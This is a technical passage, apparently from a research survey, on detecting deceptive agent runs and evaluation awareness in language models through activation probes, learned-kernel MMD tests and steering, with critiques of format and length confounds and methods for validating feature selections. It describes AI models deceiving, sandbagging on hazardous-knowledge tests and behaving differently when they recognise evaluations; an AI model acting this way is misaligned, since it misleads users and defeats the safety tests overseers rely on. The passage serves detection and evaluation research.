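with the same constant $c$ for every run. The expression in brackets is the witness function. The score is therefore one number for the whole stack and contains no breakdown by layer or coordinate.

### How early the runs differ

The main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC was 0.894 when Li and colleagues included every step before the decisive one, and 0.904 when they left out the last seven of those steps and retrained. Leaving out fewer steps gave 0.849 to 0.884. With 250 test runs of each kind, the sampling error is about 0.015, so the results are far above chance, but the difference between 0.894 and 0.904 could be noise.

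Another problem with comparing the windows is that shorter runs would drop out, because a run needs at least eight steps before the decisive step to have any left after seven are removed. Li and colleagues do not give the number of runs in each window. All eight of their detectors, including the seven trained on other windows, scored highest on the earliest window, most likely because the runs in that window are easier to classify. The result shows that the outcome is predictable early in some runs, but not that the signal is equally strong seven steps earlier in the same runs.

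Detectors trained on one window also worked on the others, mostly with AUROCs above 0.80. The windows overlap, which weakens this as evidence of a stable signal. For example, if 15 steps precede the decision, one window averages all 15 and the next averages 14 of them.

Li and colleagues then applied the same eight detectors, without retraining, to the first step of each run, then the first two steps, and so on. The mean AUROC rose from 0.512 after one step to 0.800 after ten, but after eleven most detectors were close to chance again. A signal that accumulates steadily should not vanish in one step, so this drop may reflect a change in which runs are long enough to include. The low value after one step may mean that the information is absent at that point, or that a detector trained on averages of many steps is unable to detect it from one.

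### What else separates the runs

Run length is one possible cue. Hidden states tend to change as a transcript grows, so an average over 24 steps may differ from an average over 11, whatever the agent is about to do. If agents that end up deceiving typically try more or fewer alternatives first, length alone would predict the outcome. The windows before the decisive step vary in length from run to run, while the first ten steps have a fixed length. The mean AUROC was 0.80 on the first ten steps, compared with 0.85 to 0.90 on the windows. A length cue would produce this gap, but so could using the detectors on data unlike their training data. A classifier given only the number of steps would help show whether length is the cue, but the study doesn't include one.

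Task type could also confound the comparison. If the data contained two equally common types, with 80 per cent of runs deceptive in one and 20 per cent in the other, a detector that recognised only the type would have an AUROC of 0.80. The term $\mathcal L_{\text{type}}$ is a sensible precaution against this, but Li and colleagues don't report results without it or separate results for each type, so we can't tell how well it works. Training on four types and testing on the fifth would be a stricter check.

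The individual tasks may differ too. The agent ran at temperature zero, which makes a model give nearly the same response to the same prompt, so the honest and deceptive runs must come almost entirely from different tasks. Any task feature that makes deception more likely is therefore a potential cue. Guo and colleagues found, for example, that strict output formats made deception much more frequent. The near-chance result after one step is some evidence against a cue this simple, since the prompt is there from the start.

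Sampling each task repeatedly at a higher temperature would give honest and deceptive runs of the same task. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) did this with exam questions in *Telling FIBS*. They gave the model a hint that pushed it towards an answer it did not believe, sampled each question up to 16 times, and kept pairs of honest and deceptive answers to the same question. They also balanced their training data for length and number of messages.

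Some runs labelled deceptive may be honest mistakes. An agent that doesn't notice that a file is irrelevant may answer confidently from it, which would meet the benchmark's criteria for deception. The kernel might then separate agents that noticed the problem from agents that missed it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their labels describe behaviour, not intent, but they don't explain how they assigned the labels or chose the decisive steps.

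Many of these cues would also be visible in the transcript, so a classifier that reads the text up to the same step might do as well as the kernel. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the hidden states contain any warning beyond what the text shows.

### The steering direction does not come from the kernel

To test whether the difference affects behaviour, Li and colleagues changed the hidden states while the agent ran. For each layer, they subtracted the mean of the deceptive training runs from the mean of the honest ones within each task type, then averaged over the types. They added the resulting direction, multiplied by 2, at every layer in the runs that the detector flagged.

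| Outcome without steering | Flagged runs | Honest after steering | Deceptive after steering | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 216 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Honest | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |

Steering made 56.0 per cent of the flagged deceptive runs honest. Over all 500 test runs, the share of honest outcomes rose from 50.0 to 71.6 per cent. Unlike a detection result, this is evidence that the direction has a causal effect.

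But steering towards honesty also made 13 of the 48 flagged honest runs (27 per cent) deceptive. At temperature zero, even a small disturbance can change the course of a run, so some of the 121 conversions may not be due to the specific direction used. The study has no control with random directions of the same size. The strength of 2 also gave the highest share of honest outcomes on these same test runs, so the 56.0 per cent is probably somewhat too high.

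Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, did include random directions in a smaller steering experiment. They computed a direction from a model playing deceptive and honest roles, then added it while the model responded to 27 scenarios in which it had a reason to hide a fact. Disclosure fell from 0.48 to 0.20, while two random directions had no comparable effect. But the answers also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the direction may work through their style of speaking.

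The agent study used the kernel to choose which runs to steer and the class means to set the steering direction. The successful steering therefore supports using the class means, but doesn't show that whatever the deep kernel responds to influences behaviour. It also doesn't locate features, because the direction has an entry for each of the 204,800 coordinates. Ranking those entries by size would depend on each coordinate's scale and would miss any difference between the classes other than a difference in means.

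A direction can be read from a kernel, as Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) show in *Kernelized Activation Steering*. They move an activation $x$ uphill on the witness function. With honest runs as the target and a linear kernel, $k(x,y)=x^\top y$, the uphill direction is the difference in means, the same for every $x$. With a Gaussian kernel of lengthscale $\ell$, it is

$$\frac{1}{\ell^2}\left[\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}k(x,h)(h-x)-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}k(x,d)(d-x)\right]$$

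which points towards nearby honest runs and away from nearby deceptive ones, and so varies with $x$. The same calculation is possible for a deep kernel by differentiating through its network. Steering along the result would test the function that the detector actually uses. It would still give a different direction for each run instead of one list of features.

### What a nonlinear kernel adds to a linear probe

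Linear probes are the standard way to detect deception from activations, but Li and colleagues do not compare their kernel with one. A probe might well have performed similarly, because the steering result suggests that the class means differ in a way that affects the model's behaviour.

Linear probes often fail on kinds of deception that they were not trained on. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, each on one of six datasets. The probes' average AUROC was 0.983 on the kind of data they were trained on and 0.732 on the other five datasets, and 6 of the 30 transfers were worse than chance. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving tested two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities on models that they had trained to lie. The median balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted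 lies but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration error in a prominent 2025 result by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, rather than the reported 96 per cent or more.

A common reason is that a probe learns something that merely accompanies deception in its training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes that probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions often flag fiction and role-play. A probe can also transfer well for the same reason. The linear probe in *Rift* (2026) had an AUROC of 1.000 when tested across geography, science and history, but it may have learned the template that all three sets of lies shared.

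Al Zami and colleagues show how high a score such cues can produce. In one of their datasets, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916, and one in 40 random directions scores above 0.926. On the replies where lies and honest denials are the same sentence, their three main role-play directions scored 0.71 to 0.72, no better than the best random ones. An AUROC of about 0.9 on agent runs is therefore weak evidence about deception without similar comparisons, such as the same detector with an untrained network.

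The same problem affects attempts to find the right directions from a probe's weights. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets, where its AUROCs were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. They expressed the activations in 100 principal components, the directions along which the training data vary most. Using labels from the new datasets, they searched for the best components for each one. The search selected 7 to 14 components per dataset, and these transferred much better on the two harder datasets. Selecting the same number of components by the size of the original probe's weights did only about as well as using all the activations, so the components with the largest weights were not the ones that transferred.

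Nonlinear probes do not clearly solve this problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on agents that pursued a hidden side task. On the larger models other than Kimi K3, all four types of probe scored within 0.05 AUROC of one another. On Kimi K3, a linear probe reached 0.89, a small neural network reading the same activations reached 0.94, and probes that combined many layers and tokens reached 0.98. Performance kept rising with more training data. The probes also detected most of the trained lies that Cooney and colleagues' detectors had done badly on, so a broad training set may matter at least as much as a flexible detector.

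Unlike a linear probe, a deep kernel can detect differences that leave the means equal. This helps if deception produces such differences. But the same flexibility lets the kernel use more kinds of accidental cue, and the test set may not expose cues specific to the training tasks, because all its agent runs come from the same five task types.

### No check against known features

Apparently nobody has published a study that uses a kernel learned on language-model activations to estimate each feature's relevance and then checks those estimates against features known to differ, though several studies do part of this.

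Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, come closest on activations. Their kernel measures distance with a matrix $M$:

$$k_M(x,z)=\exp\left(-\tfrac1L\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M(x-z)}\right)$$

where $L$ sets the scale. If $M$ were diagonal, its entries would play the part of squared ARD weights. The other entries let the kernel pick out combinations of coordinates, which an ARD kernel cannot do. The method fits a predictor with the current kernel, computes how strongly the predictor responds to each direction in the activations, uses the result as the new $M$, and repeats. The leading eigenvectors of $M$ then serve as the directions for a concept.

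With the best single layer, this kernel and linear regression had nearly equal F1 scores on a truthfulness benchmark, both on Llama 3.1 8B (0.881 and 0.887) and on Llama 3.3 70B (0.909 and 0.907). The learned kernel scored much higher than linear regression on one test of harmful requests with the 70B model (0.850 against 0.669), but lower on toxic conversations with the 8B model (0.566 against 0.648). Beaglehole and colleagues judge the directions by how well they detect and steer concepts, not by comparing them with a known answer. They also point out that the direction that best separates two classes can be very different from the one that turns one class into the other.

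Mitsuzawa (2025), in *Word Sense Detection Leveraging Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, selects individual coordinates using the aggregated sparse ARD method. The data are 100-dimensional word embeddings built from a Japanese newspaper, one set for each year from 2003 to 2020, rather than a language model's hidden states. The words that changed most in the selected coordinates in 2011 were "disaster victim", "evacuation" and "recovery", which fits that year's earthquake. In 2009 they were "economic depression", "golf" and "carbon", and Mitsuzawa suggests that "golf" may reflect a young player's victory that year. As with the photographs of cats and dogs, there was no known correct set of coordinates to check the selection against.

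Other work on language models does not use learned kernels. *MMD-Flagger* (2025) detects hallucinations by computing the MMD on hidden states with two kernels chosen in advance. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) tests sparse-autoencoder features one at a time. It compares confident with uncertain answers, and correct with incorrect ones, to find which features respond to only one contrast and which respond to both. According to the paper, even features selected this way may reflect a question's difficulty or subject.

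*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) includes a check against a known answer, using images. A star in each picture revealed its class, and the learned matrix $M$ picked out the star's pixels.

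## Does a difference between evaluation and deployment reveal evaluation awareness?

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model with this ability could behave better in tests than in ordinary use, which would make safety tests misleading. If we look for this ability by comparing activations on evaluation prompts with activations on deployment prompts, we will nearly always find a difference, because the prompts themselves differ. Evaluation prompts usually come from benchmarks with a rigid layout, such as a question followed by four lettered answers, while deployment prompts come from chat logs. Any network that processes text has to represent that difference, even if it can't recognise a test.

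Sample splitting and post-selection corrections can't show whether a difference between evaluation and deployment reflects evaluation awareness. They protect against differences that arise by chance, and this difference is real. A more powerful test would only detect it with fewer samples. Localisation can correctly identify features that differ, but those features may respond to formatting such as lettered options and line breaks.

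### What the first probes measured

Most of the evidence comes from linear probes. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama 3.3 70B. In their preferred training set, each pair contains the same question, such as whether the model knows it is undergoing an evaluation, answered "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. The probe's direction is the average difference in activations at the answer. On 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), each labelled as testing or deployment, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for a count of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. It also generalised better than their five other probes to other benchmarks and collections of user queries.

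Both halves of a training pair have the same format, so the probe can't have learned benchmark layout from the difference between them. But the prompts used for scoring differ in format. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts classified as tests were often more structured, and that the probe sometimes mistook users' maths questions for tests.

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how easily the SAD prompts can be separated into testing and deployment. A classifier that used only which words occur, ignoring their order, had an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choices" pointed to testing, and words such as "write" and "message" to deployment. Noël then built directions with no information about evaluation, by randomly flipping the sign of each training pair's difference before averaging. On four Qwen2.5 models, these directions reached between 70 and 116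 per cent of published scores, where a score is the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so this doesn't show that the 70B probe also lacked information about evaluation, but it does show that a high score on these prompts is weak evidence of evaluation awareness.

Comparisons between models also depend on the wording used to build the probe. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of probe to 15 models and found that scores rose with size. Noël combined six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of suggesting deployment, always around identical task text. Across the four Qwen2.5 sizes, score correlated positively with size for 21 of the 36 combinations and negatively for the other 15. Two directions built from the same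 wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means identical directions), whereas directions built from different wordings averaged 0.37. Chaudhary and colleagues' trend remained after Noël corrected for picking the best layer, the only correction Noël could apply to it, but the trend comes from one set of wordings.

### Crossing context with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two explanations by varying context and format independently:

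| | Evaluation context | Deployment context |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT prompts, rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats |

The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the prompts, with instructions to preserve the user's task and not to mention evaluation. Devbunova also removed length as a cue in the standard comparison. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the chat messages 113, so she sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of chat messages for each bin. This gave 1,076 prompts of each kind with similar lengths.

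She then trained linear probes on the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As in earlier work, she trained the standard probe only on benchmark questions and casual chats. She trained the paired probe on all four cells, so format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each layer-24 probe classified as evaluation.

| Training | Benchmark questions | Casual evaluation | Casual deployment | Deployment in benchmark format |
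|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's classifications tracked the prompts' format in both mismatched cells. It classified 94.5 per cent of the rewritten deployment prompts as evaluation and none of the casual evaluation prompts. It classified at least 94.3 per cent of the rewritten prompts as evaluation at every layer reported, from 8 to 31.

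As a control, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the chats in an academic tone without changing their structure, and the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. So neither formal language nor rewriting by DeepSeek-V3 explains the 94.5 per cent. Some benchmark rewrites at first included answers, and removing these raised the rate from between 55 and 70 per cent to about 94 per cent.

Devbunova concludes from the paired probe's success that it learned the context, but it may have learned which dataset a prompt came from. (This is an inference from the study's design, not one of its findings.) All the casual evaluation prompts come from MuTual, and all the deployment prompts derive from ShareGPT. A probe that recognises MuTual and the three benchmarks would score just as well without representing evaluation. The held-out prompts can't rule this out, because they come from the same datasets.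 A better check would be to train without GSM8K and test on it, or to add a second source of casual evaluation prompts.

MuTual is also a weak stand-in for a casual evaluation. The original task is to continue a dialogue, and the dialogue's opening line alone is ordinary conversation. The standard probe's 0 per cent in this cell may therefore be reasonable. Devbunova acknowledges that the study covers one model, uses only linear probes and relies on proxies.

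### A direction without a clear location

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, reused the four cells and asked models directly whether each prompt was an evaluation. The best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on the four cells, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491.

Nayan and colleagues also tried to locate the difference inside Gemma 3 1B using a sparse autoencoder. The probe's direction predicted the context, but it was diffuse. The closest autoencoder feature had a cosine similarity of 0.198 with it, which accounts for only 4 per cent of the direction's squared length. The features most aligned with evaluation decoded to digits and capital letters, and those most aligned with deployment decoded to fragments of other languages. They treat this pilot as exploratory.

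Their published averages for three features show what a crossed comparison can reveal. They picked these features because each was more active, on average, on evaluation prompts than on deployment prompts. The table, calculated from their figures, gives the mean activation on evaluation prompts minus the mean activation on deployment prompts.

| Feature | Benchmark questions minus casual chats | Within benchmark format | Within casual format |
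|---|---|---|---|
| 134 | −9.2 | +1.6 | +5.2 |
| 547 | −12.2 | −1.1 | +30.8 |
| 15800 | +11.3 | +10.6 | −1.0 |

The first column shows the usual comparison, which mixes context with format. It gives the wrong sign for feature 134, which is more active on evaluation prompts within both formats but much less active on benchmark layouts. The differences for the other two features change sign between formats. Feature 15800 probably responds to the phrasing of benchmark questions, since its top tokens are words for "statement" in several languages, even though it looks like the best evaluation feature in the usual comparison.

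Only feature 134 differs in the same direction in both formats, but it is a poor candidate for a sign of evaluation awareness. Rewriting the casual chats in a formal tone lowered its activation by 7.0, more than either difference between contexts. The averages also have no standard errors, so its difference of +1.6 may be noise.

### Evidence for more than formatting

Steering offers some evidence that the probe directions influence behaviour. Nayan and colleagues added a contrastive direction at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The success rate of harmful requests changed by 7.5 percentage points, falling when they steered the model towards deployment and rising when they steered it towards evaluation. Random directions had no comparable effect. However, a direction for benchmark format might also influence behaviour.

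Another of their results is weaker than it looks. A probe trained on SAD prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten versions, while the model's own accuracy at recognising tests fell from 0.575 to 0.338. But the rewriting templates add the same fixed text to every prompt, so the probe can still use the original difference in format.

Nguyen and colleagues used steering to counter sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Their model answered 58.6 per cent of questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, or 15.6 per cent when instructed to sandbag. Steering with the best sparse-autoencoder feature recovered about 25 per cent of the lost accuracy, and features related to deception, testing or multiple choice were generally the most effective. However, a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8 per cent. The questions have four options, so random guessing would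 score 25 per cent and count as a recovery of

$$\frac{25-15.6}{58.6-15.6}\approx 22\%$$

The emoticon feature may simply have disrupted the model's ability to choose wrong answers on purpose. Accuracy with the best feature was about 26 per cent, barely better than guessing. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5 per cent, whereas adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83 per cent. These results could mean that sandbagging was partly uncovered, but they fit targeted noise about as well, a possibility Nguyen and colleagues raise themselves.

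*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper by Montoya, Haskins and Adams, provides stronger evidence. They trained models to use type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in evaluation-like contexts. When they resampled a Nemotron model's reasoning to remove every detected mention of evaluation, a 7.0 per cent gap in type-hint use remained. In a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the gap was 65.3 per cent.

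Their linear probes were trained only on contrasts outside coding but still worked on the coding responses, with AUROCs of 0.81 for Nemotron and 0.71 for Qwen3.5. A probe that detected only the layout of its training prompts would be unlikely to transfer this way. But the models had been deliberately trained to tie their behaviour to evaluation, so they may represent evaluation more clearly than ordinary models do.

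### When the format is the cue

Format may also be how a model recognises a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their answers. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90 per cent of the stated reasons in models below 5 billion parameters and about 60 per cent near 12 billion. Stated reasons may not match a model's internal computation, but these results make it risky to dismiss format as a nuisance. If format is the cue, controlling for it removes part of the recognition that the researcher wants to study. A feature that detects lettered options would then be part of the mechanism, though it would represent the cue rather than the conclusion that the prompt is a test.

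To separate the two, a researcher needs to know which prompts the model recognised as evaluations. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The sign appeared on 99.7 per cent of MMLU questions, 14.8 per cent of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and 5.0 per cent of prompts from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Labelling prompts by source would put HarmBench on the evaluation side and WildChat on the deployment side, although this model marked WildChat prompts as evaluations more often than HarmBench prompts.

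With the sign as the label, Donnelly and colleagues could compare prompts from the same dataset. Ten probes built on the original model predicted the sign poorly. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four datasets, and the contrastive directions had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. Wording was still a problem within a dataset. Every prompt from the reasoning benchmark BBH began with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

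One contrastive direction was near chance as a detector but still effective for steering. Pushing activations towards evaluation raised the sign's rate on HarmBench from 5.0 to 40.8 per cent, and pushing the other way lowered it to 0.2 per cent. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a similar mismatch between detection and behaviour in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. In six models, directions from 16 matched pairs separated WildChat from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, but the absolute correlation between probe scores and what the models wrote about being tested stayed below 0.19. The two prompt sets again differed in format as well as context.

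### An MMD test within each format

No published study appears to have run a learned-kernel test on a crossed design, but the existing methods fit together easily. Let $E_B$ and $D_B$ be the activations on evaluation and deployment prompts in benchmark format, and $E_C$ and $D_C$ those in casual format. Instead of comparing $E_B$ with $D_C$, the test compares contexts within each format and adds the results:

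$$T=\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2(E_B,D_B)+\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2(E_C,D_C)$$

Adding squared MMDs prevents opposite effects from cancelling. If a feature rises with evaluation in one format and falls in the other, the pooled difference in means can be zero while both terms of $T$ are positive. *An Empirical Comparison of Parametric and Permutation Tests for Regression Analysis* (2017) describes a similar remedy for randomised experiments, adding up the absolute effects in each subgroup.

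The procedure would be as follows:

1. Split the prompts into a training half and a test half, keeping each prompt with its rewrites.
2. On the training half, fit one set of ARD weights to the within-format comparisons.
3. On the test half, shuffle the context labels separately among benchmark prompts and among casual prompts, and recompute $T$ each time.
4. Test each selected feature separately in the two formats. Keep it only if it differs in both, in the same direction.

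An ordinary permutation test requires benchmark and casual prompts to be interchangeable, which they are not. Stratified permutation shuffles only within each format, where prompts are interchangeable if context makes no difference. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general result for any confounder with separate categories. For confounders in general, *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) proves that no valid test has useful power without further assumptions. Prompt length is closer to this harder case, because few prompts have exactly the same length and sorting them into bins controls for length only approximately.

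A feature that responds only to format has the same distribution in both contexts within each format, so it adds nothing to $T$. But if it has one value for all benchmark prompts and another for all casual ones, it is constant within each comparison, and the researcher has to remove it before fitting, like any constant feature.

Rejecting with $T$ shows that contexts differ in at least one format. To claim that a feature differs in both, the researcher can use the larger of its two p-values. If the feature does not differ in one of the formats, this value falls below 0.05 at most 5 per cent of the time, even when the two tests are dependent. Dependence does matter for $T$. In Devbunova's data, the deployment prompts in benchmark format are rewrites of casual ones, and shuffling the formats independently would break that link. $T$ therefore needs either separate source prompts for each format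 or a shuffle that keeps each pair together.

The rule reduces power. If each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a feature and the tests are independent, both will detect it only 64 per cent of the time. The tests also still need a correction for the number of features. For more than two formats, *Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter* (2021) gives a method for finding features associated with the outcome in at least a chosen number of formats. *Derandomized knockoffs* (2022) describes the strictest version, which requires an association in every environment (here, every format). Both papers use the conditional definition of a differing feature.

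### Several sources in every cell

Stratifying by format does not remove the differences between datasets. On Devbunova's casual prompts, the test would compare MuTual with ShareGPT and very probably reject the null hypothesis. If the test shuffles whole datasets instead of individual prompts, each context has only one dataset. Swapping the two leaves the squared MMD unchanged, so the p-value is 1 however many prompts they contain. As with single data points, the p-value can fall below 5 per cent only with at least four datasets per context.

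Presenting the same tasks with different announcements avoids the need for many datasets, but the permutation test must then shuffle the evaluation and deployment labels between wordings. Noël's six evaluation wordings and six deployment wordings can be labelled in 924 ways, so the p-value can be as low as 0.002. This tests whether the model responds to announcements of evaluation, which is easier to establish than whether it recognises an unannounced test.

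Researchers can also vary the task and the agent's environment independently. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes using records from staff at the UK's AI Security Institute working with the coding agent Claude Code. Real tasks let researchers separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. The first kind may be unavoidable, because many safety tests involve high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in practice.

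### From probes to learned kernels

The format confound affects learned kernels as well as probes because it is a property of the data. A held-out classifier test is an MMD test, and a flexible kernel can use any difference that a linear probe can. When context and format coincide in the training data, the power criterion does not distinguish between them. The 94.5 per cent figure is specific to Devbunova's probe, but a kernel trained on the same two cells could easily make the same mistake.

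The paired result applies in part to two-sample tests. If a linear probe can separate the contexts within both formats, the distributions differ in both, and a Gaussian MMD test would detect the difference given enough data. As with the probe, that difference may reflect dataset identity.

Earlier failures to find a signal don't show that a learned-kernel test would also fail. The probes that missed Donnelly and colleagues' section sign were linear, so a kernel might succeed where they failed if recognition leaves the means unchanged. The cosine similarities from Gemma 3 1B don't predict ARD weights either, because they measure geometric alignment with one direction, not how well each feature separates the contexts. But if the difference is spread over many weakly shifted features, the power criterion will tend to give similar weights to all of them and to many features that differ only by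 chance. Even a successful test would then return a long list of features instead of locating the difference, and a different basis could shorten or lengthen that list.

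## How can a claimed location be checked?

The easiest ways to check a list of features from a fitted kernel need only activations that are already saved, and the most demanding require changing the model's activations while it runs. A list may pass one check and fail another, because chance, confounding and redundant copies cause different mistakes.

### Comparing a condition with itself

The first check uses only the honest prompts. The researcher splits them at random into two groups and runs the whole pipeline, including the choice of layer, penalty and cut-off, as if the groups were two conditions. The groups differ only by chance, so every feature the pipeline selects is a false finding. If it selects 35 features on average in twenty such runs and 40 in the real comparison, most of the 40 are probably noise. This check quickly identifies a method that always returns some features, like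 the first method of Mitsuzawa and colleagues.

A comparison between two halves of the honest prompts must use the same sample sizes as the real comparison. Splitting 200 honest prompts leaves 100 in each group, which makes chance differences between means about 41 per cent larger than in a comparison of 200 with 200. The researcher can either cut the real comparison to 100 prompts per condition or keep the full sample by shuffling the labels of all 400 prompts.

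If self-comparison finds no features in twenty independent runs, the true rate of false findings could still be as high as 14 per cent, and runs that reuse the same prompts are not fully independent. Self-comparison also can't reveal a confound. If all evaluation prompts have lettered options and no deployment prompts do, both halves of the evaluation set have the same layout, so a pipeline that picks out layout features would pass.

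### Planting a known difference

Self-comparison measures false findings, but a method that never reports any features would pass. To measure what a method misses, the researcher takes the same two groups and shifts five chosen features in one of them by, for example, 0.5 standard deviations. The researcher then knows which features differ, and the data still have the correlations, skewed distributions and nearly constant features of real activations. Repeating this with different shifts, sample sizes and features shows when the method fails to find the shifted features.

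Jiang and colleagues produced a small example of such a curve with text. They mixed texts that discuss baseball in slang into a large collection and asked a language model to find unexpected correlations, 1,000 texts at a time. The model found the correlation between baseball and slang in none of ten batches when 0.2 per cent of the texts were planted, in four at 0.5 per cent and in all ten at 1 per cent.

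The planted difference should resemble a real one. Adding a constant to a sparse-autoencoder feature would make it active in every text, which any method would detect. It is better to raise the share of texts in which the feature is active, using activation values from texts where it is naturally active.

A fair trial includes shifts in whole groups of correlated features as well as in single ones. If a feature has a correlation of 0.95 with its neighbour, it varies by only 0.31 standard deviations once the neighbour's value is known. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations in that feature alone is therefore unusually easy to detect, and it makes the neighbour a suppressor variable. Real behaviours would often shift both features.

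In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) did the reverse, keeping a few real signals and turning the other features into noise. Their data recorded the activity of 4,088 genes and the rate of vitamin B2 production in 115 samples of a bacterium. They left six genes intact, drawn at random from the 200 most strongly associated with production, and shuffled the other 4,082 across samples, using the same shuffle for every gene to preserve the correlations among them. A lasso regression with its penalty set by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes.

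The same trick works on activations if a few features keep their condition labels and the rest are shuffled across conditions. But shuffling breaks the link between the intact features and their near-copies, which makes the task easier than the real one.

### Refitting on new splits

If a list of features reflects the conditions rather than one particular sample, refitting on other prompts should return much the same list. Two random lists of $k$ features from $D$ share $k^2/D$ on average by chance, which is 0.4 for lists of 20 from 1,000 features. An overlap of five is far above that, but 15 of the 20 features in each list still differ. The two fits should use separate prompts, because two random halves drawn independently from the same data share half their prompts on average, which inflates the overlap.

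Stability selection, the method that Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced, builds a final list from many refits:

1. Draw a random half of the prompts in each condition.
2. Run the selection method on that half and record which features it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep every feature that appears in at least a share $\pi$ of the lists.

If each fit selects $q$ of the $D$ features on average, the expected number $V$ of irrelevant features in the final list satisfies

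$$\mathbb E[V]\le\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)D}$$

for any $\pi$ above one half. With 20 selections per fit, 1,000 features and a threshold of 75 per cent, the bound is 0.8. On the gene data, four of the six intact genes now ranked above every shuffled one. All six did when Meinshausen and Bühlmann also added randomness to the lasso itself.

The bound assumes that the method does no worse than random guessing and that the irrelevant features are exchangeable. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) points out that, in practice, exchangeability means each irrelevant feature is equally likely to be selected. Activations will usually violate this assumption, because an irrelevant feature correlated with a shifted one is selected much more often than an isolated one.

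*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) removes both assumptions by drawing the halves in disjoint pairs and bounding the number of rarely selected features in the final list, whether or not they are relevant. In the paper's example, each fit selects 50 of 1,000 features, so the average feature has a 5 per cent chance of selection. If the final list keeps only features selected in at least 60 per cent of fits, it contains on average at most a quarter as many features with a below-average chance as a single fit does. A formatting feature that appears in 95 per cent of the fits does not count as an error under this bound, so stability protects against accidents of sampling but not against a confound present in every sample.

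Features that are near-copies of each other cause the opposite mistake. If a sparse method picks one of two copies at random, each appears in half the lists, so both miss a 75 per cent threshold although the difference is real. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention that one can instead count how often at least one member of a set appears. For activations, the researcher could group strongly correlated features before looking at the labels and apply the threshold to the groups. This locates the difference less precisely, but often the data will not support a more precise location.

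### Keeping and removing the selected features

Held-out prompts allow a more direct check, using two tests. One uses only the selected features and the other uses all the rest.

| Selected features alone | All other features | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference detected | None detected | The selected features carry most of the detectable difference |
| Difference detected | Difference detected | The selected features differ, but so do others, possibly copies |
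| None detected | Difference detected | The selection missed the difference |
| None detected | None detected | The difference lies between selected and unselected features, or the tests lack power |

The result in the last row can occur even with unlimited data. If the conditions differ only in the correlation between features 1 and 2, and the selection contains only feature 1, neither test can detect the difference, although a test on all features together can.

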